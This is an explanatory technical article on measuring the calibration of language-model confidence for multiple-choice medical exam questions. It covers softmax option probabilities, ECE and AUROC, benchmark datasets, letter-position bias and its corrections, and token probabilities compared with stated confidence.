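# Calibration of language-model answer probabilities on multiple-choice medical questions

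## What calibration means for answers to medical exam questions

When a language model answers a multiple-choice medical question, it computes a probability for each option, and the probability of the option it selects serves as its confidence in the answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct. Exam questions are well suited to measuring calibration because each has a fixed list of options and a known answer, so anyone can count how often answers with a given confidence are correct.

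### From a question to a confidence

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. In one question from its professional-medicine part, a surgeon removes a 33-year-old man's thyroid because of cancer and ties off several bleeding vessels on the left side of the neck. Afterwards, the man's blood calcium is low. The candidate must choose the vessel whose damage explains this: a branch of the costocervical trunk (A), of the external carotid artery (B) or of the thyrocervical trunk (C), or a tributary of the internal jugular vein (D). The answer is C, because the artery that supplies the parathyroid glands, which regulate calcium, branches from the thyrocervical trunk.

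Hendrycks and colleagues put the question and its options into a prompt that ends with the word "Answer:". A language model continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and for each possible next token it computes a raw score, the logit. Here only the logits of the four letters matter. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing by the total:

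p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(A)) + exp(z(B)) + exp(z(C)) + exp(z(D))]

where z(k) is the logit of option k. With invented logits, the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Option | Logit | exp(logit) | Option probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.06 |
| B | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.16 |
| C | 3.5 | 33.1 | 0.74 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.04 |

The model selects C, with a confidence of 0.74. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all four would change nothing. C's logit is 1.5 higher than B's, which makes C about 4.5 times as probable as B. Doubling every logit would keep C the most probable answer but raise the confidence to 0.94. A model can therefore choose answers well and still be badly calibrated, because the same choice can come with very different confidence. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*,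 obtains confidence this way from two models of about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, do so with a nine-billion-parameter model.

### The calibration condition

Suppose someone collects every answer that a model gives with confidence p. If the model is calibrated, a share p of them is correct, and this holds for every value of p between 0 and 1:

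P(correct | confidence = p) = p

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates perfect calibration with 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. A single wrong answer doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated. If the correct answer to the thyroid question had been B, a confidence of 0.74 in C would still have been compatible with perfect calibration, because about a quarter of answers with that confidence should be wrong. A finite test can't check calibration exactly, because hardly any two questions receive the same confidence. Researchers therefore group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's accuracy with its mean confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, and maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest.

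Confidence calibration is a fairly weak requirement because it concerns only the option with the highest probability. It does not constrain the other three, so the 0.16 on B could be meaningless even in a model that passes. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, distinguish it from two stricter kinds. Classwise calibration applies the requirement to each letter separately. Multiclass calibration requires the whole set of four probabilities to match the frequencies with which each option turns out to be right. A doctor who wants to know how seriously to take the runner-up diagnosis needs something closer to multiclass calibration, which a low ECE computed from confidence alone doesn't establish.

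### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Three invented models, each answering 100 questions, show how a model can do well on one of these properties and poorly on another.

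| Invented model | Confidence and results | Accuracy | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.98 on 60 answers (50 right), 0.94 on 40 (30 right) | 80% | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Constant | 0.65 on all 100 answers (65 right) | 65% | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Wrong scale | 0.45 on 50 answers (45 right), 0.30 on 50 (20 right) | 65% | 0.38 | 0.77 |

The overconfident model would get the best exam mark. But its confidence implies about four errors in 100 answers, and it makes 20.

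The constant model satisfies the calibration condition perfectly, but its probabilities don't help find its 35 errors. *Calibeating* (2022) makes the same point with an example in which it rains every second day. One forecaster predicts each day correctly, and another always gives a 50% chance of rain. Both have a calibration score of zero, the best possible, but the first has a Brier score (the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome) of 0 and the second has one of 1/4.

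The model on the wrong scale is underconfident throughout, but its probabilities still rank its answers usefully. Replacing 0.45 with 0.90 and 0.30 with 0.40 calibrates it without changing any answers. Replacing probabilities this way cannot give the constant model a useful ranking, because every answer would still have the same probability.

On 2,816 English questions, Mariya measured an accuracy of 0.561 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against a mean confidence of 0.948. The model gave more than 0.99 confidence on 68.9% of the questions and got 65.6% of those right. It was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.734 (computed from the margin between the top two options). After a one-parameter correction, the second model, Jais-adapted-7B-chat, had nearly the same confidence on most questions, with 77% of its answers in two bins around 0.27 to 0.35, little above chance.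 Its ECE on the English questions was only 0.042, but its AUROC was 0.600.

A model can rank cases well even when its probabilities are poorly calibrated. The clearest example comes from hospital records, not exams. Lee and colleagues' model ranked patients by their risk of dying in hospital with an AUROC of 0.926, but its probabilities had an ECE of 0.286. A two-parameter correction, fitted on a small number of labelled patients, reduced the ECE to 0.007.

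Larger or more accurate models are not necessarily better calibrated. In a comparison across clinical specialties, *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-70B had the highest accuracy on paediatric questions, about 89%, but was less well calibrated than Llama-3.1-70B, which got about 85% right.

### Why confidence matters, and where the question began

A medical user who knows only that a model is right 56% of the time can't tell which answers to check. Confidence can help identify them, as in Guo and colleagues' example of a diagnostic network that passes a case to a human doctor when its confidence is low. Wang, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering*, warn that confident errors endanger patients and that constant doubt makes a system useless. Selecting answers by confidence can greatly reduce errors even with a mediocre model. When Mariya kept only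 the fifth of English questions on which Qwen's top option led by the widest margin, the error rate fell from 0.439 to 0.098. This result depends only on how the answers are ranked, so it requires discrimination but not calibration. Calibration matters when someone uses the number itself, for instance to judge whether an answer at 0.9 is safe enough to leave unchecked. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, likewise recommends choosing a method for its discrimination when setting a threshold for withholding answers, and for its calibration when showing confidence to clinicians.

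Meteorologists studied calibration long before machine-learning researchers did. A table that Hallenbeck published in 1920, reproduced by Silva Filho and colleagues, groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed eight (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%. In 1977 Murphy and Winkler reported in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that forecasters in American forecasting programmes were able to give reliable probabilities. Machine-learning researchers later applied the idea to classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found in 2005 that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-way decisions, but in 2017 Guo and colleagues found that newer, deeper networks were more accurate and much more overconfident. In 2020 Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3's average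 confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, depending on the subject. The same year, Jiang, Araki and colleagues tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* and found them poorly calibrated. In one of their examples, which asks what produces oxygen and sugar, T5 gave respiration a probability of 1.00 and photosynthesis 0.00.

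### The question sets

Most of the medical questions in this field come from four collections. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) uses all four, and the last column below shows how many questions it uses from each.

| Set | Source | Options | Chance accuracy | Split sizes | Questions usually scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English) | US medical licensing exams, real and mock | 4 (5 in one release) | 25% (20%) | 10,178 training, 1,272 development, 1,273 test | 1,273 |
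| MedMCQA | Indian postgraduate entrance exams, real and mock | 4 | 25% | 182,822 training, 4,183 development, 6,150 test | 4,183 |
| PubMedQA | Abstracts of research articles | 3 (yes, no, maybe) | 33% | 500 for cross-validation, 500 test (expert-labelled) | 500 |
| MMLU, six medical subjects | Practice and course questions found online | 4 | 25% | 123 development, 1,089 test | 1,089 |

Most MedQA questions describe a patient and then ask for a diagnosis, a treatment or a mechanism. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), who introduced the dataset in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, randomly deleted one wrong option from each American question to leave four. A five-option release also circulates, so two papers that report "MedQA" results may have used different versions. Lee and colleagues tested both and scored 72.5% with five options and 75.4% with four.

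MedMCQA questions are much shorter than MedQA questions, averaging 15 words against 109, according to *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026). That paper's system, built on a seven-billion-parameter model, answered 59.2% of a MedQA sample correctly but only 44.0% of a MedMCQA sample. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) took its training questions from mock and online tests, its development questions from one national exam (NEET PG) and its test questions from another (AIIMS PG). The test answers are not public (*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, 2024), so researchers score models on the 4,183 development questions, though some use fewer. Mariya kept the 2,816 marked as having a single correct choice. A is the correct answer to 33.7% of these, so a program that always answers A scores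 almost nine points above the nominal chance level.

PubMedQA has a similar problem. The dataset (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) takes research questions from article titles and supplies each abstract without its conclusion. Two annotators with medical training labeled 1,000 of the questions, and the correct answer is "yes" for 55.2% of them. A model that always answered "yes" with a confidence of 0.55, like the constant model in the table above, would be almost perfectly calibrated on this set.

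The medical part of MMLU consists of anatomy, clinical knowledge, college biology, college medicine, medical genetics and professional medicine. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) selected these subjects for a broader medical benchmark in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*. Professional medicine draws on practice questions for the same US licensing exam as MedQA, so the two sets are not fully independent.

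### Base models and post-trained models

A model's name often refers to two different things. One is the base model, which has gone through pretraining only. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that this penalty is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its average is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. If one of two possible continuations occurs 80% of the time, the average penalty is 0.50 for a prediction of 0.80 and 0.64 for a prediction of 0.95. Pretraining therefore encourages calibration, at least for next tokens in ordinary text, but does not guarantee it. Guo and colleagues found that after image classifiers could classify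 nearly all of their training examples correctly, further training still lowered the penalty on those examples by raising the classifiers' confidence.

A post-trained model is a pretrained model that has been trained further to make it useful. This further training may be instruction tuning (practice on requests paired with good replies), preference training (learning from comparisons between replies) or reinforcement learning (rewards for replies that score well). Singhal and colleagues tested both a pretrained model, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, which reached 67.6% on MedQA using several prompting techniques. In post-training, a reply can earn full marks whether the model gave it a probability of 0.75 or 0.99, so the model may lose any calibration it gained in pretraining.

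Both of Mariya's models are post-trained, and Qwen's raw ECE on the English questions was 0.386. Lee and colleagues' model is also post-trained, but its further training targeted the option probabilities, which its developers then rescaled. Its ECE on three sets of exam and diagnosis questions was between 0.028 and 0.063. The questions differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it does show that a post-trained model need not be as overconfident as Qwen was.

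## Reading a probability for each answer option

Anyone with access to a model's next-token probabilities can calculate a probability for each answer option, using the softmax from the thyroid example. But the result also depends on non-medical details of the prompt, such as a space after a colon or the order of the options. Most of the resulting distortions are easy to check for.

### The procedure

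The usual method needs one run of the model per question and generates no text.

1. Write one prompt format for all questions, with an instruction to answer with a letter only, the question, the labelled options and an ending such as "Answer:".
2. Run the model and take the log-probability of each option letter as the next token.
3. Add up the probabilities of the letters and record the total, known as the mass on letters.
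4. Apply a softmax to the log-probabilities of the valid letters. This is the same as dividing each letter's probability by the mass.

The mass, or total probability on the answer options, needs recording because rescaling hides it. Suppose A to D have probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 on one question and a tenth of those values on another. After rescaling, both questions have option probabilities of 0.63, 0.21, 0.11 and 0.05. But on the second question, more than 90% of the probability lies on tokens that aren't answers, so the four figures describe a small and possibly unrepresentative part of the model's output. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) marks every model whose mass falls below 0.99.

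Mariya followed this procedure in November 2026 with two models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, and Jais-adapted-7B-chat, an Arabic-centred model built on Llama 2. Both answered the 2,816 MedMCQA questions described earlier and 4,927 Arabic questions from MedAraBench, a collection of medical exam questions in 19 specialties. The instruction was in English even when the question was in Arabic.

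| Model and language | Mass on letters | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 1.000 | 0.561 | 0.948 | 0.386 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 1.000 | 0.430 | 0.916 | 0.486 |
| Jais, English | 0.899 | 0.369 | 0.611 | 0.242 |
| Jais, Arabic | 0.926 | 0.308 | 0.618 | 0.309 |

The two question sets differ in subject, level and number of options, so the table can't isolate the effect of language on calibration. The comparison between models is also imperfect because each model needs its own chat template. On the English questions, Jais put about a tenth of its probability on tokens other than the option letters, mainly the word "The". Its accuracy was 31.5% on questions where the letters had low total probability and 41.1% on the others.

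### Scoring the text of the option instead

A researcher can also compute the probability that the model assigns to the words of each option. The log-probability of an option is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and a softmax over these sums gives option probabilities. Summing penalizes long options, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. The standard fix is to divide each sum by the number of tokens, but this can change which option is most probable.

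In an invented example, a two-token option has token probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, and a five-token option has a probability of 0.6 for each token. The products are 0.10 and 0.078, so the short option ranks first with an option probability of 0.56. After length normalization, the scores are 0.32 and 0.60, and the long option ranks first with 0.65. There is no principled reason to treat either figure as the model's confidence. Common wording also raises an option's score, whether or not the option is correct.

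Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried length-normalized scoring on open models after removing the letters from the options. Accuracy usually fell, and they advise against the method. They use "cloze" to mean scoring the option text, whereas *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), a study of medical models, uses it to mean scoring the letters.

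### Prompt endings and the space before the letter

Most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat "D" and "D" with a space in front as different tokens. In Llama 3.1, their token IDs are 35 and 423. If a prompt ends with "Answer:", the natural next token includes the space. If the prompt already ends with a space, only the bare letter fits.

Published studies use both conventions. *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 paper on tokenization (not the comparison of clinical specialties with the same short title), measured the difference on MMLU for 15 models. Reading the token that includes the space raised accuracy for every model and lowered ECE for 12. For the base model Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.9% and ECE fell from 2.6 to 0.5 percentage points. Qwen 2.5 72B also overtook Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on the leaderboard. But the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of about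 20 points with either token, so the choice of token can't explain that model's overconfidence.

A researcher can check prompt endings by trying a few on a small sample and comparing the total probability the model assigns to the answer letters. In Mariya's trials with Qwen, this total was 1.000 for two endings, 0.888 for one with a trailing space, and 0.263 for another. Mariya chose among them by this total rather than by accuracy, which avoids tuning the prompt to the test answers.

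A prompt ending that works for one kind of model may fail with another. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested four prompt designs, each with three solved examples, on base models, instruction-tuned models and reasoning models (which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering). The table gives the mean probability mass on the answer letters.

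| Prompt design | Base | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, ending "Correct Answer:" | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| No instructions, ending "The correct answer is" | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Instructions, ending "The label of the correct answer choice is" | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Instructions, ending with an answer tag | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.002 |

Müller and colleagues used the "Correct Answer:" design for their final results. It is the best design on average, but base models given this prompt put less than a quarter of their probability on the answer letters. Comparing base and post-trained models under the same prompt may therefore partly measure how well each type follows the format.

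Structured decoding guarantees a letter by allowing the model to produce only the tokens A to D. This also makes the total probability mass on those tokens 1, so researchers need to measure the mass before turning on structured decoding. A forced letter doesn't show that the model understood the task. Some software also returns only the 20 most probable tokens. For the base version of Gemma 3 27B, no letter was among those 20 on any of the 25,316 questions, and Müller and colleagues left the model out of this part of their study.

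### Several spellings of one letter

A model may split the probability of one answer among several tokens with the same meaning, such as "C", "c" and the Arabic letter jeem. On a sample of 20 Arabic questions, Jais assigned about 42% of its next-token probability to Arabic letters. To correct for this, Mariya added the probability of each Arabic letter to that of its Latin counterpart before rescaling. This had the following effect on all 4,927 Arabic questions:

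| Jais on Arabic questions | Latin letters only | Latin and Arabic letters |
|---|---|---|
| Mass on letters | 0.476 | 0.926 |
| Accuracy | 0.297 | 0.308 |
| ECE | 0.310 | 0.309 |
| AUROC | 0.592 | 0.579 |
| Share of answers that are C | 28.5% | 59.6% |

Counting only Latin letters and counting both Latin and Arabic letters gave different answers to 1,746 questions (35.4%). Of these, 385 were right only with Latin letters, 439 were right only with both alphabets, and 922 were wrong either way. ECE hardly changed, and the small differences in accuracy and AUROC could be due to chance. Accuracy and ECE are averages over the whole set, so they can stay the same while a third of the answers change. Only the probability mass on letters and the number of C answers showed signs of a problem. On English questions, adding the Arabic letters changed no answers.

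The fuller count captures nearly all of the model's output, but it also shows a strong bias toward C, which was the correct answer to only 23.7% of the Arabic questions.

### Preference for a letter or a position

Jais is an extreme case of a common fault, a preference for certain answer letters. In a sample of MMLU questions in which each letter was correct equally often, Zheng and colleagues found that the 30-billion-parameter Llama model answered A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Moving every correct answer to position A raised the model's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. The preference also affects calibration, because it raises the model's confidence in answers at the favoured letter and lowers its confidence in the others.

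A model may favor an option because of its letter or its place in the list. To separate these causes, Zheng and colleagues measured how much each model's hit rate varied with the position of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points. Shuffling the labels, so that B might stand beside the fourth option, reduced it only to 5.1, while removing the labels reduced it to 1.0. The letters were therefore the main problem for GPT-3.5, but removing them didn't help some other models, such as Llama 2 70B. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order didn't help.

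One check compares how often the model picks each letter with how often that letter is correct. A stricter check reruns each question with its options in other orders and counts how often the model's chosen option changes. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) rotates the options through every position and reports the share of questions on which the chosen option changes. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* applies several reorderings to MedMCQA questions. One swaps only the wrong options, which tests whether their order matters when the correct answer stays in place.

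#### Averaging over option orders

The most direct remedy is to ask the question in several orders and average. With four options, four rotations put each option at each letter once. The averaged probability of option *o* is

p(o) = [P₁(o) + P₂(o) + P₃(o) + P₄(o)] / 4

where P₁(o) is the probability of whichever letter stands beside *o* in the first order, and so on. Researchers often call this CAPE, after a method that averages predictions over several versions of a prompt. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) uses the four-rotation version with 18 instruction-tuned models. *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* (2024) uses ten random orders instead, and *SupportCal* (2026) includes rotation averaging among the label-free corrections it compares on MedMCQA. Options such as "both A and B" stop making sense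 after reordering, so questions that contain them need rewriting or removing.

Averaging over option orders cancels letter preference, but Zheng and colleagues found that it also flattens the option probabilities considerably. When different orders produce different confident answers, the average spreads probability across those answers. An overconfident model may therefore look better calibrated after averaging even if it has no consistent favourite letter.

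Rotating the options puts each one in every position once, but it doesn't balance which option comes directly before which. In the orders 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123, option 2 comes directly after option 1 three times, and option 1 never comes directly after option 2. If seeing one option just before another affects the answer, averaging over these orders can't cancel the effect. In the orders 1243, 2314, 3421 and 4132, each option still appears in every position once, and it also directly follows every other option once.

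*Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) tested balanced designs of this kind (Williams designs) on six-option questions. On two 2026 models, the balanced orders cut the part of the Brier score caused by option order by 61% and 40% compared with rotation, though the absolute gains were only 0.005 and 0.008. The benefit was more visible in the answers, which changed less often on all seven models, by 4.3 to 7.8 percentage points. The balanced design needs no more runs than rotation, so there is little reason not to use it.

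#### Estimating the letter preference once

Four runs per question quadruple the cost. PriDe, the method Zheng and colleagues propose, estimates the preference for each letter on a small sample and removes it from all other questions. It assumes that the observed probability of a letter is proportional to a product:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option beside the letter)

The prior is the model's general inclination towards the letter, and the belief is what it would assign to the option without that inclination. In a full set of rotations each letter stands beside every option once. Averaging a letter's log-probability over the rotations therefore adds the same total belief for every letter, and the differences that remain come from the prior:

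prior(letter) = softmax of the letter's average log-probability

PriDe averages these priors over the sample. For every other question, it runs the model once, divides each letter's probability by that letter's prior and rescales. It doesn't need to know the correct answers. If the sample is 5% of a set of four-option questions, PriDe averages 1.15 runs per question instead of four.

An invented version of the thyroid question illustrates both remedies. Suppose the model would assign the four vessels probabilities of 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.10 if the option letters had no effect, and its prior for the letter B is twice its prior for any other letter.

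| Option | One run | Average of four rotations | One run divided by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, costocervical trunk | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B, external carotid artery | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C, thyrocervical trunk (correct) | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| D, internal jugular vein | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In this example, a single run selects the wrong vessel because of the letter beside it. Both remedies restore the right answer. Dividing by the prior also recovers the model's underlying probabilities exactly, since the example satisfies PriDe's assumption. Real models satisfy it only approximately. Zheng and colleagues found that priors estimated in one subject area worked reasonably well in others, but accuracy fell slightly when the areas were very different. They recommend re-estimating the prior when the type of question changes.

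The two methods can also work together. On one 20-option task in the *AnyJev Technical Report*, averaging over rotations lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.737 to 0.720, and adding a letter prior raised it to 0.790. Nobody has yet tried such a correction on Jais's preference for C, but Mariya lists it as future work.

### Questions with different numbers of options

MedAraBench has 3,966 questions with four options, 959 with five and two with six. The softmax must cover only the letters that a question uses, or some of the probability will go to options that don't exist. The lowest possible confidence also varies, from 0.25 with four options to 0.17 with six, so a confidence of 0.27 is close to a blind guess on a four-option question but somewhat more informative on a six-option one.

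When questions have different numbers of options, the chance level is the average of one divided by the number of options, here 0.240. A letter prior estimated on four-option questions doesn't cover the letter E, so each number of options needs its own prior. Reporting results separately for each number of options is the simplest way to check that the mixture isn't causing the overall ECE.

### What the wrong options do

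Listing answer options lets a model eliminate candidates and gives it a chance of guessing correctly. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) measured how much this affects calibration by asking nine models the same general-knowledge questions twice, once without options and once with the correct answer alongside three plausible wrong ones. The study used the confidence that models stated in words, not the probabilities they assigned to the answer letters.

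On the hardest set, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73% when the prompt included the answer options, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.450 to 0.037. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 5% to 44%, and its ECE fell from 0.810 to 0.361. On the easiest set, GPT-4o's ECE rose slightly, from 0.071 to 0.083, although its accuracy improved.

An ECE measured on multiple-choice questions can't be used as an estimate of ECE on open questions, where the model has to produce the diagnosis itself. Measuring calibration on open questions requires removing the options from a sample and measuring again. Calibration may also depend on how plausible the wrong options are, because a question with three absurd alternatives is a much weaker test than the same question with three plausible ones.

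### When the written answer differs from the first token

Letter scoring measures only how likely the model is to begin its reply with each option's letter, and the full reply may choose a different option. This mismatch is a risk with Jais, which tends to begin with "The" and could then name any of the options. Researchers can check for it by letting the model answer freely on a sample of questions and counting how often its written choice matches the most probable letter.

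If the first-token answer and the written answer often differ, one can read the letter's probability at the point in the reply where the letter appears, or ignore the first token and score the written answer. Scoring free text requires matching it to an option. *A, B, C, or Stable?* ignores differences in capitals and spacing, and where simpler matching fails, it compares numerical representations of the meaning of the reply and each option. If no option is similar enough, it leaves the question unscored. Unscored questions need to be reported, because a model may give unclear replies mostly on questions that are hard for it.

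These precautions apply to models that produce text. They matter less for models trained to return option probabilities directly.

### What written reasoning does to the letter's probability

Many models now reason in writing before they answer. This tends to make them more accurate, but it changes what the probability of the final letter means, because that probability now depends on the written reasoning as well as the question. If the reasoning concludes that the answer is C, the model will almost certainly answer C, whether or not the conclusion is right.

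The uncertainty has moved to an earlier point, where the model might have reasoned differently:

P(C | question) = sum over possible reasoning texts *r* of P(r | question) × P(C | question, r)

Suppose a model reasons through the same question ten times, reaching C in seven runs and B in three, and the chosen letter has a probability of 0.99 in every run. Any single run then shows a confidence of 0.99, although the model's overall probability of answering C is about 0.70.

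*Mind the Gap*, the 2025 tokenization paper, found that asking Llama 3.1 8B for step-by-step reasoning on MMLU raised accuracy from 63.9% to 70.1%, but ECE also rose, from 0.5 to 3.75 percentage points.

Müller and colleagues found in 2026 that the effect varies by model family. They read the probability of the final answer letter on four sets of mostly science and mathematics questions. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral, nearly all the probability was on one letter. In DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3, the probabilities were more spread out, and calibration was about as good as or better than in the corresponding base models. The written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 covers several options, which may explain the difference, but the researchers didn't test this by changing the training.

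The Magistral result deserves extra caution. The model often failed to finish reasoning, so Müller and colleagues cut its text off at 4,096 tokens and added a sentence telling it to answer. Long reasoning also caused trouble for Qwen3, which produced no usable letter on 6,242 of 25,316 questions with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Raising the limit to 10,240 tokens and using structured decoding reduced that to 58.

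### Token probability against stated confidence

The simplest alternative to reading probabilities is to ask the model how sure it is. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, Journal of Medical Internet Research, 2025) compared the two approaches in nine models, using 2,522 of the US questions from MedQA. Each model completed a fixed sentence with a letter, then rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers recorded the rating and the probability of the letter token, without rescaling that probability. The table shows the AUROC of each measure.

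| Model | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 |

For every model, token probability was better than stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Stated confidence was almost always above 80 and usually a multiple of five, so it barely distinguished the two. The gap was widest for Llama 3.1 70B, which got 96% of answers right when its token probability was above 99%, and 59% of the rest. The researchers chose that cut-off to suit these same questions, so it would probably work slightly less well on new ones.

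Calibration was weaker than ranking. All nine models tended to be overconfident on both measures. The calibration error (computed with bins adapted to the spread of the data) was below 10 percentage points for GPT-4o but above 40 for Phi-3-Mini. Some of the larger models had a smaller error with stated confidence than with token probability. Changing the prompt made little difference, except that adding three solved examples raised the AUROC of token probability from 0.70 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.73 to 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B.

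The researchers queried all nine models in 2024, and by the end of 2025 GPT-5, Llama 4, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 had succeeded them. None of the nine was a reasoning model, and the researchers left out Claude and Gemini because neither gave access to token probabilities at the time. The study is good evidence that, in models that answer immediately, letter probabilities contain information that stated confidence lacks, but it provides little evidence about current models that reason first.

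### Models that expose no token probabilities

Without token probabilities, a user can ask for a confidence figure or run the question several times and count how often the model gives the same answer.

Older models were poor at stating confidence. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) asked 12 of them to divide 100% among the options for each of 1,965 questions. Mean confidence was 76.1% when the models were right and 74.4% when they were wrong.

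Newer models do better on average. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered and explained its choice, then scored how certain the answer was when given a second prompt.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
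| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

These errors are much lower than Qwen's 0.386 on MedMCQA, partly because of higher accuracy. A model that always states 95% and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of only 0.05. The ECE figures alone don't show how well stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but Boie and colleagues also plotted it separately for each group in a supplement.

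Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, measured the ranking and calibration of stated confidence and of agreement over repeated answers. They gave four models 94 multiple-choice cases with ultrasound images and ran each case 20 times. Agreement was the share of the 20 runs that gave the most common answer, and stated confidence was taken from the first run.

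| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, agreement | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Agreement has a clear advantage only for Gemini. With 94 cases, the differences for the other two models are well within the margin of error. For GPT-4o, the fourth model, neither measure ranked answers reliably better than chance. Han and colleagues also multiplied agreement by the mean stated confidence for the same answer, which gave ECEs of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.19 for the three models in the table. Some of that improvement comes simply from multiplication lowering the scores, which usually reduces an overconfident model's error. For example, if 12 of 20 runs choose an option with a mean stated confidence of 80%, the combined score is only 0.48.

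Müller and colleagues found stronger evidence for repeating prompts in their larger benchmark of science and mathematics questions. They ran 12 models ten times on each prompt. Agreement between runs tracked accuracy closely, while the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models showed no relation to accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, the models judged each option separately as right or wrong, unlike in a simple vote. This difference may help explain why agreement did better there than on the ultrasound cases.

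Running the model repeatedly on the same question approximates the sum over reasoning texts given earlier, so it can recover uncertainty that a single final letter doesn't show. A precise estimate takes many runs. If a model would choose C in 70% of all possible runs, the share observed in 20 runs has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Averaging over four option orders as well, with 20 runs in each, takes 80 calls per question. More runs don't help if the model makes the same mistake every time, because the wrong answer then gets a share of 100%.

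## Computing expected and maximum calibration error

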